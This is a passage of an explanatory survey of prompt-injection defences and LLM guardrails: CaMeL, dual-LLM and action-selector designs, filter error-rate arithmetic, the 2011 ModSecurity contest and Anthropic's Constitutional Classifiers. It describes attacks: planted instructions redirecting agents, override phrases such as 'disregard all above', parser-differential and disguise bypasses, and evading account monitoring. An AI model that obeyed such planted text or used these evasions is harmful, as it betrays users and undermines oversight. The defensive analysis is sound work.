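The front end is somewhat like a parameterized query, since it keeps the instruction and the data apart until the last step. But a database never parses the value as SQL, whereas the model reads both sections with the same network and has only learned to treat them differently. The protection depends on how well that training generalizes to new attacks.

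A system can also label text by its source and still depend on a blocklist. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that ranks the operator's text above the user's, and the user's above retrieved documents. To decide whether a document is trying to override the operator, the gate searches it for role labels and phrases such as "disregard all above". It intercepted all 100 attacks in the researchers' own collection and none of the 50 harmless requests, but the collection is small and its example attack contains phrases on the list. The source labels determine which text the gate searches, but they don't help it detect an override attempt that uses other words.

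### A proof that perfect prevention is impossible

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to prove that the boundary between instructions and data is missing. A model first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "approve" gets the same embedding whether the recruiter or the candidate wrote it. Later layers then combine information from all the tokens. The proof covers models in which trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers and nothing in the design keeps them apart.

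The property at issue concerns decisions such as refusing a request, using a tool or saving something to memory. Let s be the operator's instructions, and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning but different spelling or encoding. If C is the probability of each decision, the researchers require that

u ≡ u′ ⇒ C(s, u) = C(s, u′).

This is close to the condition for a guardrail whose verdict does not depend on wording. The argument against guaranteeing it has three steps:

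1. Nobody can always work out the origin of a piece of text from the model's internal numbers. The lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), if trusted and untrusted text are equally common. TV measures how far the numbers for the two kinds of text differ, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If TV is 0.9, the best possible method is wrong 5% of the time.
2. Untrusted text has to influence the model's decisions, because a model that ignored what it read would be useless.
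3. Developers can train a model on only a finite number of spellings, while a text has endless variants. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore does not guarantee good behaviour on the others.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working only inside such a model can guarantee the property. They compare the problem with the buffer overflow, a flaw in which a computer runs an attacker's data as code because it keeps both in the same memory. Engineers needed about three decades of partial defences to contain buffer overflows.

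#### What the proof assumes and leaves open

The overlap in step 1 is certain for embeddings, because instructions and data share most of their vocabulary. The researchers assume it for the later layers. They measured the difference between system prompts and users' messages inside one small model, which grew in the early layers and shrank towards the end. But system prompts and users' messages also differ in subject and style, and their measure does not show how much two sets of numbers overlap.

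The last step of the written proof goes from "cannot guarantee" to "fails" without showing a failure. A model may still make the right decision on an untested spelling even if training does not guarantee it. In the researchers' small experiment, both models refused all five attacks, although the attacks changed the length and phrasing of the answers. The theorem as stated is only about guarantees, so it is not refuted by this error in the proof, but it gives no estimate of how often a model will fail.

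The property also differs from resistance to prompt injection, because a model that obeyed every planted instruction, in every spelling, would satisfy it. The proof is relevant to prompt injection mainly through step 3, which applies to almost anything a system learns from examples.

Pant and colleagues exempt designs that enforce the separation, such as separate networks for instructions and data, or an outside program that decides which actions to allow. They also exempt models that attach a permanent label of origin to each token, and cite an experimental model called ASIDE. The case for exempting these models is weaker, because labels would remove the doubt in step 1, but the model would still have to learn what to do with labelled text, so step 3 would still apply.

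### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Separation is easier to guarantee outside the model, because ordinary code can enforce it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six ways to build an agent on this principle, all of which restrict what the agent can do compared with a general assistant.

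In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its actions before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one message to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the address, though it can change what the message says.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a simple answer. An assistant that collects invoices, for example, would use one model per file to answer yes or no on whether that file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause a wrong answer about itself but cannot affect the answers about other files. In the recruiter's case, a candidate's hidden line might raise that candidate's own score, but it could not lower a rival's score or make the model send an email.

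The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, generalizes this. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's results under names such as `$VAR`, and the privileged model uses those names without reading the results.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, addresses a gap in the dual LLM pattern. Willison (2025) gives an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The privileged model plans the steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to read them to find the address.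 An attacker who can plant text in the notes may get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document there as planned.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For this request it might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined("Find the document he wants", notes)
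document = fetch(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter, written as ordinary code, runs the program and attaches tags called capabilities to every value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their history, so the interpreter treats `address`, which came from the notes, as untrusted. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against the security policies. If a policy allows email only to trusted recipients, for instance, the interpreter stops at the last line and asks the user to approve the address.

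| Part of the task | What somebody who edited the notes can do |
|---|---|
| The steps of the program | Nothing, because the planning model never reads the notes |
| `address` | Substitute another address, which the policy for email then checks |
| `name` | Choose another document, whose tags may forbid sending it to that person |

In CaMeL, the program corresponds to the fixed SQL command and the variables correspond to the placeholders. A web application that uses parameterized queries still has to check each customer's rights separately, whereas CaMeL both separates commands from data and checks rights in one place.

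Willison likes the design partly because it does not use more AI to protect AI. He thinks a detector that catches 99% of attacks is little use when an attacker will keep looking for the remaining 1%. Splitting the work between two models could also help privacy. The planning model receives only the user's request, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could read the user's documents, and the planning model's provider would never need to see them.

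His main worry is that someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and that a user who gets too many approval requests may start to approve everything.

### What the separation costs

The usual test of such systems is AgentDojo, which has 97 simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks and 629 test cases for planted instructions. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defence, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It also used nearly three times as many tokens.

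A later test found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, using newer models. They also tested their own agent, Randori, which tracks the origin of data in a similar way. The table shows how many of the 48 runs without an attack succeeded.

| System | Policy checks | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
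|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | off | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL | on | 18 | 18 |
| Randori | on | 36 | 31 |

CaMeL completed roughly half as many tasks with its checks on for both models. The test had only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are wide, about 25 percentage points either way. Garby and colleagues, who are presenting a rival system, attribute the drop to policies so strict that some tasks become impossible. The 77% comes from a different model and more kinds of task, so the two results need not conflict. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss in task completion "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning. But better planning will not help where the policy forbids a step that the task requires.

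The same runs suggest that planning before reading is usually enough to stop these attacks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of a task and an attack in the banking tests, and in 97 of them the attacker needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. A plan for summarizing recent payments, for example, has no step for sending money. With its policy checks off, CaMeL let through five attacks in 622 completed runs across the two models, and with them on it let through none in 588. The checks halved the number of completed tasks but stopped fewer than one attack in a hundred on this fixed set of attacks. An attacker who studied the system would presumably concentrate on the other 47 combinations, in which the plan already includes the tool the attack needs.

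Randori kept its checks on and still completed more tasks because its planning model can declare in advance that it will accept specific untrusted data. If the user says "pay the bill in this file", the plan can endorse the file's contents before the file is opened. Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded, both by exploiting such an endorsement. The attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request, and the agent followed the user's instruction and paid it. Tracking where data comes from can't prevent this, because the user asked the agent to trust the file. The agent would have to judge whether the bill was genuine, as it would with a plausible email.

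#### Leaks around the edges

Tracking data completely is also hard. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is above a certain amount, the arrival of the email reveals something about the balance, even if the message contains no figures. CaMeL blocks this simple case, but Garby and colleagues found others in which information could leak through parts of the system that the tags did not cover. CaMeL's designers had also demonstrated such leaks. Randori runs on a language whose data-tracking rules Garby and colleagues have proved correct in a computer-checked proof. The proof depends on programmers labelling each source of data correctly, and it does not cover data that a plan endorses.

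#### A test with an attacker who adapts

Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have tested most of these systems against lists of attacks that predate the defence. They therefore tested Progent, which leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a set of rules. On three groups of AgentDojo tasks with a small open model, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. An attack they wrote specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time.

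That is encouraging but thin evidence. The attack targeted the only part of Progent that relies on a language model, which writes the rules and can change them during a task. The researchers suspect that adapting the attack to Progent also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. They tried one style of attack on one weak model, and in one of the three groups no attack succeeded even without Progent. They sell security tools of this kind and describe the results as preliminary. The drawbacks were clearer. With Progent, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45% without it, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

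#### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Narisetty and colleagues also list problems that even a perfect version of such a system would leave. The labels assume that the user's message is trustworthy, but a user may paste in text from a malicious website. Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, as when a user wants every meeting request in their email added to the calendar. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each action, which brings back Willison's worry about tired users.

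These systems also control only actions. If a planted instruction makes a summary misleading, the model calls no tool, so no policy applies. The recruiter's tool has this weakness when its only output is a written opinion of the candidate.

### Why this does not help with off-limits requests

Every method so far sorts text by who supplied it, which does not help when the user makes the off-limits request. If a bank forbids its chatbot to give tax advice and a customer asks whether to sell some shares before the tax year ends, the question comes from the user the chatbot is supposed to obey. CaMeL would pass the question to its planning model as a trusted instruction. The model would plan to write an answer, and the customer would get the forbidden advice without any check failing.

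A language model that takes instructions from users is like an online shop that lets visitors type complete SQL commands. A parameterized query could not protect the shop, because the visitor's text is supposed to be the command. The shop would need database permissions that limit which tables each visitor can read. A bank can similarly limit its chatbot's actions and access to records, so that it cannot open another customer's account whatever anyone types. But these limits cannot stop the chatbot from giving tax advice, because the model learned about tax in training and can write the advice without opening a record or using a tool, which are the steps ordinary code could block.

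An operator might try to restore the boundary one level up by treating the bank's policy as the instruction and the customer's message as data. But a model that ignored every instruction in the message could not answer a request to explain how savings are taxed. The bank would have to write an instruction such as "answer the customer's question unless it asks for personal tax advice", and the model would again have to decide whether the question asks for that. Ranking the bank's instructions above the customer's determines which one wins in a conflict, but the model must still judge whether a question about a brother's shares conflicts with the policy. Pant and colleagues' definition allows for this judgment, since it lets refusals depend on what a user asks for and forbids only dependence on how the request is encoded.

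Separate channels help when a customer types an instruction and passes it off as the bank's. If the application has marked the text as the customer's, the model has the information it needs to reject the claim, though it still has to use that information correctly.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use "prompt injection" in the broader sense that includes malicious users, and they acknowledge that fixing a plan does not protect against instructions in the user's own message. Their context-minimization pattern offers some protection against those instructions. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The system turns the request into a database search for current offers, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. This stops the added text from influencing the reply, but it also discards anything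 useful the customer wrote, such as a question about delivery. The pattern works here only because the dealer can express the legitimate part of the request as a search.

### An allowlist of actions

The dealer's search is a small allowlist, since the customer's words can only select from existing offers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the idea to a whole chatbot in their action-selector pattern. The model translates the user's message into one of a fixed set of actions, and the results never go back to the model. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the password or payment settings.

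The bank's menu might let the model show the opening hours, show the page on how shares are taxed or arrange a call with an adviser. Customers who word a question about selling shares in three different ways might get different items, but none would get tax advice, because no item contains it. The bank no longer needs a guardrail that recognises every wording of the forbidden question. If the model misunderstands a message, the customer gets an unhelpful page.

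Prompt injection can do little either, as long as the model reads only the customer's message. At worst, a pasted instruction could make the model select a different item from the menu.

How safe the arrangement is depends on the items, just as Content Security Policy depended on its lists of trusted hosts, where a single unsafe host could undo the protection. An item that shows a fixed page is safe. One that transfers money needs limits on the amount and the recipient, which ordinary code can check. An item that sends a message in the customer's own words, or lets the model write a paragraph about tax, reintroduces free text. For items that need some input, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest templates, such as an SQL query with placeholders that the model fills in. The database then guarantees that the input can't change the structure of the query, which the model can't guarantee.

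But this design hardly allows a conversation, because the customer can't ask for a simpler explanation, compare two accounts or describe a problem that the designers did not expect. It works like a phone menu that accepts ordinary sentences, which suits order tracking and password resets. It would be useless for tutoring, drafting letters or writing programs, where people value the model for answers that nobody has written in advance.

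### A classifier for permitted topics

An operator who wants to allow free-form conversation can instead limit its subject. A financial company could train a classifier to recognise questions about finance and refuse all others. Like a web allowlist, this refuses by default, so it should block questions about recipes, homework and harmful subjects that nobody thought to forbid.

A classifier that allows only approved topics differs from a web allowlist because it has to judge what a message means. A program can check that a shoe size contains only digits, and everyone who reads the rule will agree on the result, but whether a message is about finance is a matter of judgement. A customer who writes that her mother has died and asks what to do next may want to close an account, and refusing her would be wrong and cruel. Someone else may put an unrelated request inside a story about a loan.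 The classifier learned its boundary from examples, so it can fail on unfamiliar wording, just as a classifier for forbidden topics can.

A permitted topic can also contain forbidden requests. The bank customers' questions about shares are all about tax, and so is the general explanation the bank is willing to give. If the bank permits the topic, the classifier lets all the questions through. If it permits only general explanations, the classifier has to distinguish them from requests for advice, which is the judgement the bank had hoped to avoid.

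## How reliable must a filter be, and how should it be tested?

A bank that lets customers talk freely to its chatbot has to rely on a classifier that will sometimes be wrong. The error rate it can accept depends mainly on how much damage one missed attack can do and how many attempts an attacker gets. The bank also has to count the harmless messages the classifier blocks, because these can far outnumber the attacks.

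### The dispute over 99%

Willison (2025) argues that some security fixes are perfect, in response to people who often tell him that a 99% effective defence against prompt injection is worth having because no fix is perfect. He says parameterized queries protect his systems completely against SQL injection, and if he makes a mistake in using them, he can correct it as soon as somebody reports it. If defences against SQL injection were only 99% effective, he adds, nothing people do with relational databases would be safe.

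His claim is about a fix "when applied correctly", and programmers sometimes forget to use a parameterized query. But each omission is in a particular line of code, so they can search for every command that pastes in user text, repair each one, and know when they have finished. Developers can't search for the 1% that a classifier misses in this way. If somebody reports a message that got through, they can train the classifier on it, but they can't tell how many other messages still get through.

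People who defend imperfect filters usually claim only that the filters give partial protection. In LevelBlue's *ModSecurity SQL Injection Challenge*, a review of a 2011 contest, the ModSecurity team wrote that many site owners wrongly expect a WAF to make them "Hack Proof". The team thought a WAF should show the owner what attackers are doing and make a break-in take much longer, so that staff have time to respond. OWASP CRS likewise presents its rules as one of several layers of protection (defence in depth).

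Willison's standard makes most sense where a complete remedy exists and people might skip it because they have a filter. That is true of SQL injection and partly true of prompt injection, since ordinary code can lock in an agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text. No such remedy exists for requests the model should refuse, so an operator who rejects an imperfect guardrail there is left with the model's own refusals, which are also imperfect.

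### A million requests, 100 of them hostile

Suppose a filter detects 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests. Of a million requests, 100 are hostile.

| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | about 5,000 |
| Allowed | 1 | about 994,900 |

The filter blocks about 50 harmless requests for every hostile one. If h is the share of hostile requests, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of blocked requests that are hostile is

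dh / (dh + f(1 − h)) = 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.0049995) ≈ 1.9%.

Better detection would hardly change this figure, because the filter already catches 99 of the 100 attacks. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the blocked requests to be hostile.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are. If automated scanners sent a tenth of the traffic, the same filter would block 99,000 hostile requests and 4,500 harmless ones, so 96% of its blocks would be correct. A vendor who tests a guardrail on a collection that is half attacks will therefore measure a higher share of correct blocks than a bank would see if its customers rarely attack.

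False alarms also affect some users more than others. A customer searching for shoes may never trigger one, while a chemistry teacher or a database student may trigger one every day.

### A hundred tries against the same filter

An attacker can try again after a failure. If each try has an independent chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of n tries passes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Against a 99% filter, 100 tries give

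1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

An attacker who makes 300 tries against a filter that catches 99% of attacks has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the filter catches 99.9%, the chance is less than 10% for 100 tries but rises to 63% for 1,000. When a filter misses a tenth as many attacks, the attacker needs ten times as many tries for the same chance of success, and a program can send those quickly if nobody stops it.

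The 63% is an illustration, not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent. Most filters return the same result for the same text, so repeating one message 100 times doesn't help the attacker. Small variations on a failed idea also tend to fail together. Both effects make the attacker's chances lower than the formula gives.

An attacker learns something about what the filter recognises from each refusal, and a method that works once will usually work again until somebody changes the filter. Other people can then use the method without having to search for one themselves. The developers of sqlmap, a program that tests websites for SQL injection, got past the filter in a 2011 contest and added several variations of their method to the program.

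### How site owners tune a web filter

Site owners can run the Core Rule Set at one of four "paranoia levels", each of which adds rules to the level below. According to OWASP CRS's *Working with Paranoia Levels* (2021), the rules at level 1 hardly ever cause a false alarm, while those at level 4 detect almost every possible attack but also flag a lot of legitimate traffic. Cloudflare offers the same four levels, uses level 1 by default, and warns that higher levels may block more legitimate requests.

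Even the lower levels need some adjustment. netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* warns that a fresh installation typically raises some false alarms, and sometimes thousands at higher levels. In an older article, netnea writes that a WAF without false positives is "probably dead".

Administrators can tune the rules without blocking customers. The Core Rule Set gives a request up to five points for each rule it breaks and blocks the request when its total reaches a limit. In netnea's *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set*, the administrator starts with a limit of 10,000, which a request could reach only by breaking at least 2,000 rules. The WAF records suspicious requests but blocks practically none. The administrator examines the records, corrects the rules that flag legitimate requests, and gradually lowers the limit.

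The usual fix for a false positive is a rule exclusion, which turns off a rule completely or only for certain fields or addresses. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* warns that writing exclusions can take a lot of work for a complex application. A database forum could turn off the rule against `DROP TABLE` for the text of posts and keep it for usernames and page numbers. The filter would then block fewer legitimate posts with little loss of protection, because the forum's owner knows what belongs in each field.

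A chatbot's operator can make less use of exclusions, because nearly everything the customer sends arrives in one field, and excluding that field would turn off the check. The operator can still raise the score needed for blocking, remove a forbidden topic, or apply different rules to different groups of users, such as the bank's own tax advisers.

### What the 2011 contest measured

The ModSecurity team invited people to attack four demonstration websites with known SQL injection weaknesses, with a T-shirt as the prize. To win the harder level, contestants had to extract certain information from a site's database without setting off the Core Rule Set's attack alarms. LevelBlue explains that a banner at the top of the page alerted contestants whenever the WAF had detected something.

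More than 650 people took part, counted by network address. The organisers' review describes nine successful entries and reports how long it took the winners to find a way past the filter:

| | Requests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 433 | 72 hours |
| Shortest | 118 | 10 hours |

The averages include only winners. Most participants found nothing or gave up, so the typical visitor would have needed longer than 72 hours. The times, which the team worked out from server logs, probably include sleep and other work. Attackers with a stronger incentive than a T-shirt might have been quicker.

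Several winners exploited the same parser differential. Databases skip comments in SQL, so ModSecurity tried to canonicalize requests by removing comments before it searched for forbidden words. When a comment seemed to have no end, ModSecurity deleted everything after it, including the attack, which the database still read. Two other entries succeeded because the organisers had left a group of rules turned off and had not applied the rules to cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser returns to a site.

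The team fixed the comment problem during the contest by checking a request after each transformation. This stopped another contestant who was about to win the same way, and he needed a further trick to succeed. A filter can therefore withstand attacks longer when its owner responds to them.

The team also concluded that simple text patterns could never cover everything SQL allows. It added a rule that treats a request as more suspicious if a field contains four or more special characters. The rule catches many disguised attacks, but it also counts against harmless text such as "size: 8 (wide-fit)", which contains four.

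TaoSecurity's *SQL Injection Challenge and Time-Based Security* (2011) treated the shortest time as a deadline, giving a security team at most ten hours to notice the attacker and close the hole. The deadline helps only if the attacker practises on the real site. Many winners also tested their requests on a public demonstration page for the Core Rule Set, and since the rules are free, anyone can install a private copy and practise there unobserved. The owner of the real site might then receive only the request that works.

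### Do better guardrails have to refuse more?

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that reducing the harm that gets through always means blocking more harmless text, making the answers worse or slowing the system down. They tested 22 setups, which were open-source guardrails, commercial services, and general language models prompted to act as judges. Some test sets contained attacks, and others contained harmless prompts, including alarming-sounding ones about medicine or law.

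They scored each guardrail with F1, a measure that combines precision P (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall R (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect guardrail scores 1. On collections of harmless prompts, a high score means few false alarms. The table shows four of the setups.

| Guardrail | Harmless prompts that sound alarming | Attacks, collection SAGE | Attacks, collection WildJailbreak | Seconds per check |
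|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Content Safety | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.07 |
| Llama Guard | 0.971 | 0.897 | 0.636 | 1.0–1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning step by step | 0.857 | 0.986 | 0.895 | 7.9–8.6 |
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.843 | 0.05 |

Azure's service raised almost no false alarms in this test, but it missed nearly all the attacks in SAGE. It did much better on two other attack collections, so it was not simply broken. The reasoning judge caught far more attacks but raised more false alarms, and it would make a customer wait about eight seconds.

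The study compares finished products without varying any one product's strictness, so it shows that no product was best at everything, but not that improving on one measure always worsens another. However, when the researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash a more detailed description of the policy, its score on WildJailbreak rose from 0.778 to 0.862, while its score on alarming but harmless prompts barely changed, from 0.963 to 0.957. The trade-off holds when an operator changes only the threshold of an existing classifier, but a better classifier can improve on both measures.

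All the authors work for Enkrypt AI, whose service did well in the comparison. The judges are models from 2024. The attacks came from collections and were not adapted after a guardrail blocked them.

### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

Small tests cannot show that a filter stops 99% of attacks, even attacks like those on the list. If a filter stops all n attacks in a test, the 95% confidence upper bound on its true miss rate is about 3/n. Alam and colleagues' gate intercepted all 100 attacks in their collection, so it could still miss up to 3% of similar ones. It let through all 50 harmless requests, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 6%. To show that false alarms are rarer than one in 2,000, a tester would need to run about 6,000 harmless messages without a false alarm.

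A larger list reduces this uncertainty but doesn't show what happens when the attacker studies the filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and usually got past them, although few attacks had succeeded in most of the original tests.

A test therefore needs people or programs that can see the filter's responses, change their approach and put in a realistic amount of effort. It should report that effort, as the ModSecurity team did, because a lack of successful attacks is weak evidence if the attempts were brief.

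### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed results for a guardrail of this kind. The guardrail blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that it starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes thousands of example questions and answers for each category, and other programs translate, reword and disguise them. The researchers train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs. The output classifier updates its judgement with every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

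#### The tests of 2025

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy.

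An improved version of the classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by just 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. In tests, automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time against the model with the improved classifiers.

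According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people then attacked a public demonstration for a week, spending roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 conversations. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If the demonstration had ended after five days, Anthropic could have reported complete success.

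#### The successor of 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) report that further testing found ways past the 2025 design, partly because it judged questions and answers separately. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the question. This is a sensible response to a parser differential, because a classifier that reads only the answer has less information than the model, which has also read the question.

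The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers split the work into two stages. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal numbers by learned weights and adds up the results. The model has already computed those numbers, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores.

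Filtering in two stages eases the problem of rare attacks. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe, because each one only triggers a second check. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

The combination also works better than either part alone. The researchers found that the errors of the probe and the separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in 10,000 if their errors were unrelated, but filters of the same type tend to miss the same attacks.

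The table compares four designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| Design | High-risk flaws found | Attack attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
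| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to measure. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% as much compute as the model it protects. Its summary also reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those figures come from different tests. The older one came from a sample of only 5,000 conversations, in which the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. The paper's table, which uses a rebuilt version of the old design, shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third.

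The gain in safety is less certain than the last line suggests, because it rests on a single flaw. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 flaws on average, but would still have produced one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, and the one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. These are good results, but they are not enough to estimate the flaw rate precisely.

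The reward programme produced no universal jailbreak against the two-stage design without the probe, but experts working outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether the same experts attacked the final system. They expect attackers to keep developing new methods and recommend regular testing by people, because a team that relies only on automated tests may tune its filter to those tests.

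Testers also have to attack the whole installation. In the 2025 programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged a problem. Cunningham and colleagues found other faults of this kind and treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement. The ModSecurity team had learned a similar lesson after forgetting to turn on some of its rules.

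### One bypass or many useful answers

Willison was disappointed that Anthropic asked the people attacking its 2025 prototype to find a single universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues paid smaller rewards for partial success, but they chose the goal of a universal jailbreak because they think an untrained person trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers at many steps and could not easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

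They illustrate this with a simple model. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For a process with ten steps that each need a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

This calculation also assumes independence, which here favours the defender. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because the same method works at every step, which is why Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks. Willison's objection still applies to harm that needs fewer answers. An attacker may also already know most of the steps and need help with only one. The researchers present the model as an illustration.

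The disguises that got past the 2025 classifiers also made the model less useful. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly when asked plainly, 32% with one such disguise and 49% with another. The difference between the two disguises suggests that somebody may find one that reduces accuracy even less.

A web attacker often needs to succeed only once. In Su and Wassermann's example of an online store, a single request returned every credit card number in the database, and the attacker could check the result immediately.

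#### Watching accounts over time

When an attacker needs many answers to cause harm, the operator can look for a pattern across an account's messages. The filter from the earlier calculation catches 99% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages. A customer who sends 100 harmless messages would trigger 0.5 false alarms on average, and only about one such customer in 6,000 would trigger five or more. An attacker who sends 100 hostile messages would trigger 99 alarms on average. The filter can therefore separate the two accounts quite reliably, even though 98% of its blocks in the earlier calculation were wrong.

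The weak point is again the assumption that false alarms are independent. A toxicologist or a chemistry teacher may set off the same false alarm every day, so a person should examine the account before the operator closes it. That requires staff and records of customers' conversations, which some customers will not want the operator to keep.

Anthropic points out that its public demonstration made attacks easier than they would be in practice. An automatic grader told attackers whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal would have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the classifiers when it discovered a weakness.

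Attackers can respond by spreading their questions over many accounts or by practising elsewhere, as the contestants of 2011 did. They can practise on a downloadable guardrail, such as Llama Guard, without alerting the operator, but they can test a probe that reads a private model's internal numbers only through the operator's service.

Monitoring helps least when a model can act. If a hidden instruction in an email gets an agent to send one payment or one confidential file, a single successful attack is enough to cause harm, as it is with a database. The attacker may have practised on a different copy of the agent, so the victim's account may show no earlier alarms. Willison's objection to a 99% filter is strongest in these cases.
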